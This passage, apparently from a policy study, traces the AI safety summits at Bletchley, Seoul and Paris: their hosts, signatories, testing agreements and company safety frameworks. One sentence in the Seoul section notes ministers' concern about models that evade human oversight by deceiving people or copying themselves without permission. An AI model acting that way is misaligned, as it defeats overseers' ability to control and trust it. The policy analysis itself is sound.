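Britain invited AI developers to the summit alongside governments because the developers had the models and did nearly all the testing. Sunak complained that they were "marking their own homework". Clifford added that private companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats, and that competition would push them to release models sooner. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and he doubted that the company could wait that long again.

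The main argument against inviting AI companies was the risk of regulatory capture, where companies steer regulation to suit themselves. Large companies may welcome costly rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Participants in Britain's consultations raised this concern. The summit made no binding rules, but it gave a few firms unusual access to the leaders who might later regulate them.

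Nine developers attended the second day. Seven had made voluntary safety pledges to the White House in July, and Britain added Elon Musk's company xAI and the French start-up Mistral, which publishes models for others to download and modify. Mistral represented one side of the argument over such open models, which Clifford described as among the hardest at the summit. Supporters say open models allow outside scrutiny and keep a few American companies from controlling the technology. Opponents reply that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it has been published.

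The invitations also gave the government some leverage. Officials encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and seven did on 27 October. Velasco and colleagues say that the early summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. Two of those writers worked at Google DeepMind, so they were close to the subject but not impartial.

Restricting the second day to a smaller group probably made it easier to discuss testing in detail, but it excluded Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria from that discussion, even though people in those countries would use the same models. Clifford listed the divide between "AI makers" and "AI takers" among the questions the summit had left open. Martin predicted that governments representing most of the world's population would not follow what risked looking like an Anglo-American discussion.

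### What the governments signed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They included the United States, China and the hosts of every later summit held or planned so far (South Korea, France, India and Switzerland). New Zealand joined in October 2024.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed that the developers of such models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing.

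They also planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each country would develop its own policies in response, cooperating with others "as appropriate". They backed a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and agreed to meet again in 2024.

The Declaration's drafters made it easy to sign. It created no legal obligations and included favourable words about innovation, development, privacy, fairness and national differences. Still, Clifford told MPs that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious before the negotiations. Later meetings could start from the Declaration's common definition and from the admission by both the United States and China that the risks could be catastrophic.

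### The agreement on testing

Far fewer governments joined the second day's agreement. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed a commitment to test models before release, but he seems to have confused the two days. The UK government's official statement of the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists only Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, along with the companies.

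These participants agreed that developers and governments should work together to test the next generation of models, both before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where this was safe, and work towards common standards. Britain's main contribution was its new AI safety institute, which grew out of the taskforce.

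Officials described the agreement in stronger terms than its text supports. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed in the statement to provide access to their models, but the statement contains no explicit promise by any company to do so. The promise appears in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which Britain issued alone. According to that summary, the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He said Britain was not asking for the models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, because its testers needed only the kind of access the public would have.

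Some participants wanted to go much further and proposed making the voluntary commitments legally binding, testing models while companies were still training them, and presuming certain models dangerous until their developers proved otherwise. The chair's summary records these ideas as matters for the later summits in Korea and France. Their absence from the agreement shows that in one meeting Britain could get the companies and its closest partners to accept a common plan for testing, but not a penalty for ignoring it.

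### Criticism of the guest list, the publicity and British policy

The organisers had planned for around 100 participants, and about 150 came. Many groups felt left out. In reply, the government pointed to 24 other events, some of them with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. According to the UK government's summary of these consultations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), participants raised concerns about jobs, discrimination and deepfakes. However, they had no part in negotiating the texts. The limit on numbers was easier to defend than the choice of whom to invite. On that choice, Mian could say only that the civil society groups invited held a range of views.

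Others saw the summit as domestic publicity. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, described it as Sunak's attempt both to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure his own legacy. Sunak made this criticism easier by ending the event with a public interview of Elon Musk, which Martin called a "silly decision". But a leader who wants prestige can still conduct useful diplomacy. The objection would be stronger if the summit had produced nothing but publicity, or if Sunak had spent little time on it beforehand.

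The gap between Britain's diplomacy and its domestic policy did more damage to its credibility. Days before the summit, Sunak warned of grave dangers from AI and then said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man". Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told PoliticsHome that effective governance needed legislation.

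MPs at the November hearing pressed the same point. They noted that the United States was already preparing detailed instructions to its agencies on using AI in policing, immigration and housing, while the British government had left an AI bill out of its legislative programme. Mian replied that existing regulators had adequate powers and that Britain was ahead on frontier safety. His reply was a reasonable description of the taskforce's work but a less convincing reason for having no binding rules on frontier developers, since no British regulator was specifically responsible for them.

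### Britain and the other first movers

Britain was not the first government to act on advanced AI in 2023, and other efforts were under way when the summit opened.

| Initiative | Timing in 2023 | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process, led by Japan | Under way from May; code of conduct just before Bletchley | The G7 countries and the EU | Voluntary principles and a code for developers |
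| White House pledges | July | Seven AI companies | Voluntary safety commitments |
| US executive order | Days before Bletchley | US agencies and developers | Required reports on the training and testing of the most advanced models |
| Bletchley summit | Announced in June, held in November | 28 countries, the EU and AI companies | Declaration, testing agreement and further summits |

The Hiroshima process has the strongest claim to have come first. G7 leaders discussed a shared approach to AI in May, before Sunak announced his summit, and Britain promised to build on their work. The G7's code of conduct also gave developers more specific guidance than the Bletchley Declaration did. But the G7 is a group of rich democracies, and it could not bring in China, India or Brazil as equal participants without becoming a different organisation.

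The White House pledges came the month after Sunak's announcement and more than three months before the summit. Britain drew directly on them when choosing which companies to invite. The executive order went further than anything agreed at Bletchley because it imposed legal duties on American developers. Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI in London on the summit's opening day, and reporters wrote that the Americans had "upstaged" their hosts.

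Martin preferred to think that Britain's deadline had forced the United States to act. Cuéllar also credits the summit with spurring other governments, although his organisation, the Carnegie Endowment, had helped Britain prepare it. The timing partly supports them, since the summit may well have influenced the week in which Biden signed his order. But the order also covered privacy, discrimination and employment, so a two-day meeting in England was probably not the reason it existed.

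American officials were closely involved in the preparations, and Clifford described the contact as weekly and then daily. But Britain was acting on its own behalf. According to Radanliev and Santos, some British officials had hoped that other countries would support the taskforce in testing models from around the world. Instead, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used the summit to announce a separate American institute. The two governments evidently had different plans, and Britain could not make the United States adopt the British one.

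### What would have happened without Britain

Martin argues that the alternative to Bletchley was no summit at all, since Britain had not competed with anyone to host it. This is probably right for 2023, but the G7 code, the White House pledges and the executive order would very likely have appeared without the summit. Some government testing might also have gone ahead, because in the summer before the summit three leading companies had promised Britain access to their models.

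Without Britain, a meeting on frontier AI that included both the United States and China would have been much less likely. Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so an American invitation would have been awkward for both countries. Both belonged to the United Nations, which was setting up an advisory body on AI, but Clifford expected it to move slowly. Another country might have taken up the companies' suggestion a year or two later. But such an idea could also go unused for years, as the Lords' proposal of 2018 had, although ChatGPT had made it far more attractive by 2023.

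The best evidence that Britain won followers is that South Korea offered to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months and France offered to host the next full meeting. Both took on more work and political risk than signing a declaration requires. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a French spokesperson welcomed the "cycle" of work that the summit had launched. Britain therefore earns the grade "achieved" as catalyst of the summit series, though it has a much weaker claim to have started government action on advanced AI in general.

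Britain had less control over what later hosts would do with the initiative. When an MP asked Clifford whether the next two summits would also focus on safety, he said Britain had proposed them to Korea and France on that basis, but the decision would be "for the hosts".

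## Gathering partners and pledges: Korea and the Seoul summit

South Korea was the first country after Britain to host the summit series, and so the first to decide how much of the British agenda to keep. It had about six months to prepare for the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Korea's contribution is hard to isolate because it shared the hosting with Britain and because the "mini summit", as the organisers billed it, ended with a confusing number of documents. A reporter who attended counted six agreements in under 24 hours, but listed one of them twice (The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024)).

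### Korea's earlier summits

Korea had taken over a summit series from other countries before. In November 2010 it became the first country outside the G7 and Russia to host the leaders of the G20, who had been meeting since the 2008 financial crisis. Korea could not settle the dispute between the United States and China over exchange rates, but it did get help for poorer countries onto the agenda, and the leaders adopted a "Seoul Development Consensus" with a multi-year plan of work. The subject suited Korea, which had gone from receiving aid to giving it within a few decades.

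In March 2012 Korea hosted the second Nuclear Security Summit. President Barack Obama had launched the summits in Washington two years earlier to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Korea kept that purpose and gave more attention to radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals. A year after the Fukushima accident, it also added to the agenda the overlap between protecting nuclear plants from attack and preventing accidents. In the final communiqué, leaders encouraged countries to announce by the end of 2013 what they would do to reduce their use of highly enriched uranium. The next summit was due in The Hague in early 2014, so those attending would already know which countries had made announcements.

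This is what a facilitator does, and Korea did much the same in 2024. It accepted the main purpose of someone else's series and added a subject on which it had some standing. But the 2012 summit raises the same doubt as the 2024 one, because it was an American project and Korea is an American ally.

### Who ran the summit

Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session by video on the evening of 21 May. The next day Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and Michelle Donelan co-chaired a session for ministers in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Korea's foreign ministry held its own event, the AI Global Forum, there on the same day. Most of the participants were the same, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

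Korea seems to have played little part in choosing which governments to invite. CSIS reported that the invitations followed the Bletchley list and that China was again welcome only at the ministers' meeting.

It is harder to establish who recruited the companies. A British press release says both governments "secured" the pledges but doesn't mention who wrote the text or who approached which firm (UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024)). Of the 16 signatories, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI had attended the second day at Bletchley, so Britain already had a working relationship with them. The seven newcomers were Cohere from Canada, IBM from the United States, Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates,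 and Zhipu.ai from China. Korea very likely recruited the two Korean companies, but there is little evidence of who recruited the other five.

The wording of the pledges also offers clues about who drafted them. One paragraph commits the companies to a list of existing good practices, such as having outsiders try to break their models and protecting unreleased models from theft. The list closely follows the promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. The more ambitious part, on risk thresholds, resembles policies that some of the signatories already had. Anthropic had published one in September 2023 and OpenAI another that December, and Google DeepMind followed four days before the Seoul summit. Britain had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. Most of the ideas in the companies' pledges therefore had British or American origins, though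 this doesn't prove who drafted them.

### The documents and their signatories

The summit's documents have similar names, and some of them refer to one another.

| Document | Date | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries, and the EU | Did not sign |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May | The same ten countries and the EU | Did not sign |
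| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries, and the EU | Attended the session but did not sign |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | One Chinese company signed |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May | 14 companies | No Chinese company signed |

The leaders of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU issued the **Seoul Declaration**. These were the same governments that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. The full text, published by the Australian Government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, supports the creation of AI safety institutes, and takes note of the companies' commitments.

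In the annexed Statement of Intent, the same leaders dealt only with the science of AI safety. They intended to make their testing methods compatible and share information about models where appropriate. They also hoped to form an international network, which safety institutes later set up.

The **Ministerial Statement** had the widest support among governments. The ten countries above signed it, along with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Ministers were more specific about danger than governments had been at Bletchley. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped someone build a chemical or biological weapon, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without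 permission.

The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported that representatives of 19 countries came to the summit. If that is right, at least eight governments signed the Ministerial Statement without sending anyone. This fits the Guardian's account that the texts were largely settled before delegates arrived, and suggests that Korea did most of its work as facilitator in the weeks before the summit.

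### What China did not sign

China signed none of the three government documents in Seoul, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. It could not sign the leaders' two texts because it wasn't invited to their session. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is more significant. Chinese officials, academics and companies came to Seoul in person and took part in that day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The law firm Freshfields noted the omission in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, and the consultancy Trivium China headlined its account *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024).

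Beijing's reasons are unclear. Ministers presented their statement as building on the priorities that leaders had discussed the day before, so China may have been reluctant to endorse the results of a meeting from which the hosts had excluded it. China may also have hesitated because the text went well beyond Bletchley's general language, with promises to encourage outside testing and to work out when a model becomes too dangerous.

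China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time, so the number of participating governments fell by one. Losing China mattered much more than the smaller total to Korea, whose task as host was to gather partners, because China's presence alongside the United States had been the main reason to hold these summits outside the G7.

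Zhipu.ai's signature on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments partly made up for this. No earlier set of company pledges had put a Chinese developer under the same written promises as its American competitors. But the signature committed only the company, and the pledges were voluntary.

### What the companies promised

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the summit in France, explaining how they would manage severe risks. The full text sets out how these frameworks should work and is reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

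A company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company had reduced it. A threshold might be a capability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, or an estimated likelihood of harm. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

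The framework must also describe what the company would do if a model reached the threshold, and the safeguards that would keep the risk below it. The company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk that low. This is the strongest commitment in any of the Seoul documents. It covers development as well as release, so a company could in principle have to stop training a model it never meant to sell.

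The remaining commitments concern accountability. Companies agreed to assign staff and resources to the work, to report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and to explain what part outsiders played in judging their models. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to an unreasonable degree, but they were supposed to share those details with trusted bodies such as the government of the country where they have their headquarters, which for Zhipu.ai is China. They could also change their approach later if they explained the change publicly.

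The obvious weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether it has crossed them and judges its own safeguards. A firm could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it and still comply with most of the text. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide what was dangerous and then choose voluntarily how to respond. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

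If the two governments had insisted on common thresholds, though, far fewer companies would probably have signed by May. There was no agreed way to measure these risks, and the ministers' statement acknowledged that more evidence was needed. Letting companies set their own thresholds got rivals from four regions to accept the same procedure, and gave governments specific frameworks to challenge once they were published.

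### Why the deadline was useful

Bletchley had shown that a loosely worded promise could achieve little, because companies could always say that the details were still under discussion. Four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's safety institute test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

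The Seoul pledge committed companies to publishing a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had done so, without access to its models or any technical knowledge. A company that arrived in Paris without a framework would have to explain itself to ministers and journalists, in front of competitors that had published theirs. Neither Korea nor Britain could punish a company for breaking its pledge, so embarrassment was about the only penalty they had.

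A distant deadline also made the pledge easier to sign. No company could have written a serious framework in the few weeks before Seoul, but most could promise one within nine months. The deadline fell at France's summit, so a set of safety documents would be due there even if France preferred to discuss other subjects. Velasco and colleagues use these commitments as their example of how regular meetings turned discussion into firm promises. The Guardian's reporter found the event itself rather empty but reached a similar view, that its main use was to give everyone a deadline for agreeing and a place to announce the agreement.

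The publication deadline had limits. It only required companies to publish a framework, so a weak one met it as well as a strong one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to tell whether the companies had kept them. The deadline also expired once the Paris summit was over.

Governments committed themselves to less. In the Ministerial Statement they planned to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit, so a government that arrived in Paris without proposals would not have broken a commitment.

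### What Korea added

Korea's clearest influence on the summit series was to broaden its agenda. Bletchley had been a summit on safety, but in his opening speech Yoon announced that Seoul would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". Both the leaders and the ministers adopted all three aims, and each has its own heading in the Ministerial Statement. Under innovation, ministers promised to help small firms and universities get access to AI resources. Under inclusivity, they supported training and joint research with developing countries.

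Ministers encouraged the use of low-power AI chips to limit AI's energy consumption, and Lee promised at the close of the summit to share successful examples of them. This detail looks particularly Korean, because Korea is a major chip producer and had both a commercial interest in the idea and some expertise.

Korea also organised its own company pledge, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which 14 firms adopted at the AI Global Forum. Six were Korean (Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao). The eight foreign firms were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and Cisco joined in August. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) presented the pledge as a promise that everyone should benefit from AI. The pledge's full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge*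 (2024), covers internal risk management, support for start-ups, internships, and services for vulnerable people. It has no thresholds or deadline, so it would be very hard to tell whether a company had broken it.

Eight companies signed both pledges. The Guardian's reporter guessed that Korea wanted a second pledge because the first included only two Korean firms. That seems likely, and it is a respectable reason, since a host government needs support at home and most Korean AI companies were not building frontier models. The English-language press barely covered the second pledge.

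CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the wider agenda diluted what had made the first summit distinctive among many meetings on AI. Attendance and press coverage both fell, although CSIS thought this normal for a smaller event. Velasco and colleagues were more favourable, citing Seoul as a precedent for discussing the benefits of advanced AI alongside its dangers. They thought this approach might attract more countries without losing the focus on the most capable systems. Judging by the documents, Korea kept that focus, since safety comes first in the Ministerial Statement and takes up the most space.

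### Facilitator or venue?

British ministers were confident that Britain was in charge. Donelan described the Seoul agreements as the second phase of "our AI Safety agenda" and said Britain would keep playing "the leading role". Her department told Computer Weekly that the companies' commitments showed that Britain "continues to drive" the work. Even a Korean report on the commitments relied on a British government statement (Daum News' *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul*).

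These claims come from politicians who had strong reasons to make them, and publicity from the British and Korean governments can't settle whether they are true. Sunak called a general election on the summit's second day and lost it in July. Korean coverage had a different emphasis, with Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reporting that Yoon chaired the main session and promised a Korean safety institute.

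Britain's work after the summit is better evidence. In November 2024 its safety institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference in San Francisco to help the signatories prepare their frameworks (Tech Monitor's *UK to host November AI safety conference in San Francisco*). The organisers invited about 100 people and asked for existing and draft frameworks to discuss (UK AISI (2024)). The British government also kept the official list of signatories and had added more organisations by 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)). This evidence, the origins of the text and the nine companies carried over from Bletchley make it likely that Britain did more than half the work on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

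Korea did more than provide a venue. It changed the subject, ran a parallel forum through its own foreign ministry and gathered a separate group of companies. It also used the summit to advance its own interests, from chips to the standing of its technology firms, so it passes the test of acting on its own account. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* judged that the summit had strengthened Korea's role in AI safety and innovation. It also noted that Korea had not passed its own AI law beforehand, a gap in credibility much like Britain's. The National Assembly passed one that December.

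Korea's credit as a facilitator depends on how hard it was to win agreement to its additions. Almost no government objects to innovation or to sharing the benefits of AI, so 27 signatures for those aims don't show much skill at reconciling opponents. It was harder to get American, Chinese, European, Korean and Emirati companies, which compete with each other, to make the same promise to stop if they could not control the risks. Korea shares the credit for that with Britain and probably deserves the smaller part. It also could not keep China in the coalition of governments.

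Korea still narrowly meets the standard for "achieved" as a facilitator. It changed the priorities it had inherited, got other governments to accept the change, and helped bring rival companies under a common pledge. If the two governments' records later show that Britain drafted the pledge and recruited every company except Naver and Samsung, Korea's only achievement would be the wider agenda, and "attempted" would be the fairer grade.

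## Changing the agenda: France and the Paris summit

France hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, almost nine months after Seoul. It had more freedom than Korea because Britain was no longer a co-host, but it inherited unfinished work. The companies' safety frameworks were due, and nobody had settled the harder questions left over from Bletchley, such as binding rules.

A host that inherits a summit agenda can finish the earlier work, add to it as Korea did, or use the audience that earlier hosts gathered for a new purpose. France mostly did the last of these. It risked losing important participants and stalling the old work before the new work produced much.

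### From "safety" to "action"

The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the name in July 2024 on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She thought the word "safety" made people dwell on risks and kept them from "being on the front foot". "Action" was meant to show that governments were not "just meeting to meet". She praised the earlier summits for their voluntary commitments but did not want more such commitments. She preferred technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them.

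The organisers divided the summit into five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust workstream, and the sessions ran in parallel, so nobody could attend them all. The agenda did not mention the risk of losing control of an AI system, for which Bouverot saw no evidence at the time.

She told the podcast that the main result would be public interest AI, by which she meant helping people in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe get computing power, data and practical training. She had heard the same request from governments, companies and civil society wherever she travelled. She also doubted that frontier models or red teaming (testers attacking a model to find its faults) meant much to most citizens, and thought they would care more about AI that helped detect cancer.

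France had commercial reasons too. Its best-known AI company, Mistral, publishes open models, so a summit about openness suited it better than one about the dangers of the most capable systems. Seven months before the summit, Pouget (2024) noted in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had given frontier risks a lower priority to promote its own vision of openness and innovation, though he thought the vision still needed work. Neuillé (2025) writes in *From Safety To Action* that Macron hoped the summit would advance French leadership on AI in Europe and abroad.

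The investment announcements show how much this mattered. Macron unveiled a €109 billion package, with 35 sites identified for data centres, and proclaimed that France was "back in the AI race" (UnHerd, 2025). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe. Macron also advertised France's nuclear electricity, saying that while Americans wanted to "drill, baby, drill", France would "plug, baby, plug" (Associated Press, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025).

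None of this proves that the talk of public interest was insincere. But helping Senegal train its engineers is a different project from helping Paris attract data centres, and only one of them can make the headlines at a two-day summit.

India's role as co-chair supported the more generous of the two aims. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, attributes the invitation to France and India's strategic partnership, then 25 years old. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had been guest of honour at France's Bastille Day parade in 2023, and Macron attended India's Republic Day the following January. Ray also sees the summit as a response to criticism that poorer countries had only a symbolic place at Bletchley. France invited ninety countries, and nearly a thousand people took part.

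### What the statement contains

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full. Its signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
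- international cooperation

The priority on market concentration matched a French concern. In June 2024 France's competition authority had drawn attention to how much control the largest generative AI companies had over every stage of the business, from chips to applications. The Paris summit also gave attention to energy, which no earlier AI summit had discussed.

The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. The statement never mentions frontier AI, catastrophic harm or thresholds. Most of the governments that had backed the far more specific Seoul Ministerial Statement still signed the Paris one.

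### How many countries signed

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the statement, making 60 signatories in total. The Canadian copy lists the same names as the French president's office's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025).

Much of the confusion comes from reports that counted the two organisations as countries. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, for example, while The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58. Another list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), added to the confusion. It also numbers the countries up to 58, but includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It then lists 15 organisations, including the United Nations, the AI company Hugging Face and the university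 Sciences Po.

The figure of 61 countries is harder to explain, because the lists that name the signatories support 58. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes the figure to the Élysée, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* adds the two unions to reach 63. The Élysée said on the day that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), so three may have signed later.

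### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government declined to give its reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, so the best evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech on the second day. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Macron, by contrast, defended the need for rules.

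Vance's admirers thought the speech changed the direction of global AI policy. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach. It also meant that the US government, whose country had the most advanced AI companies, no longer accepted the premise of the first summit, at Bletchley. President Trump had already revoked the executive order that Joe Biden signed days before that summit. The United States might therefore not have signed in 2025 even if the Paris summit had been confined to frontier risks.

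There is also indirect evidence of what the United States wanted from the text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the summit, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that The Times reported three American conditions: the statement was not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two. If the report is accurate, France kept two of its own priorities over a great power's objections and lost that power's signature. Leaving out existential risk was not a concession, because the French organisers had never wanted to discuss it.

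France may have had little room to bargain by then anyway. By the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, all 27 EU governments had voted for the Union to endorse the statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

Other explanations for the American refusal are guesses. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation about the language on diversity and inclusion. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, thinks Washington feared international constraints on its freedom to regulate as it chose. The statement imposes no such constraints, but its signatories reaffirmed their support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

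A spokesperson said the British government agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it felt that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little to address "harder questions" about national security. Downing Street denied following the Americans. In July, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the House of Lords the same two reasons in almost the same words, and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

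Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that he found it difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. But Britain objected to what the statement left out. A footnote limits it to civilian uses of AI, and it does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, which had been central to Bletchley. RUSI's commentary on the aftermath, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, therefore treats the refusal as a possible sign that Britain would defend the Bletchley legacy.

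Britain's stated reasons for its refusal fit the text, but it may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, which would affect Britain, and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with him. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it would help British firms work with American partners.

France could hardly have satisfied both Britain and the United States. Britain wanted the summit declaration to deal more fully with the dangers of AI, while Vice President Vance had come to complain that governments talked about them too much.

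### The coalition gained and the coalition lost

The number of countries signing doubled between Bletchley and Paris, but this exaggerates the gain. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 22 signed again in Paris. The six that did not were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Of the 36 newcomers, 21 were EU member states, and the EU had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration as a body.

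That leaves 15 newcomers from outside the EU. They include South Africa, Morocco, Senegal, Djibouti, Thailand, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Uruguay, as well as Mexico and New Zealand, which had signed in Seoul. The African Union Commission also joined. The group did widen, but by much less than it appears from the totals.

The most important gain was China, which had held back in Seoul but signed the main document in Paris alongside France and India. China Daily (2025) emphasised the statement's open and inclusive approach and its aim of narrowing digital divides, both easy for China to support.

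China probably did not give up much. It accepted a reference to AI that is "human rights based", but the text supports open models only "in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves each government to apply its own rules. The signatories also looked forward to the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

France's coalition was stronger in Europe and somewhat stronger in Africa, and it included China again, but it lost Britain and the United States. Those losses might be tolerable for a statement about access or energy use, but they would severely weaken an agreement on how to test frontier models, because those two countries had the most experienced government testers and many of the companies developing those models.

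### The argument over the agenda

Supporters of the narrow agenda think France gave up something no other meeting could replace, because Bletchley had been the one place where governments considered what would follow if the leading companies built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Ó hÉigeartaigh described risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised" in Paris. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged their own sessions in hotels around the city on security threats and company safety frameworks. The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley was discussed in a back room.

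Some of the disappointment came from high expectations. Five months earlier, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate government testing of frontier models. He also imagined the summits developing safeguards that an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, might later monitor. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, told Axios (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025) that major risks from AI were near enough that world leaders should take them far more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

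Velasco and colleagues had a more practical worry, that a wide agenda might make agreement on anything harder because it brings in many more companies and draws the meetings into broader quarrels, such as those over regulating social media. They also asked whether all these subjects needed governments to act together at this level.

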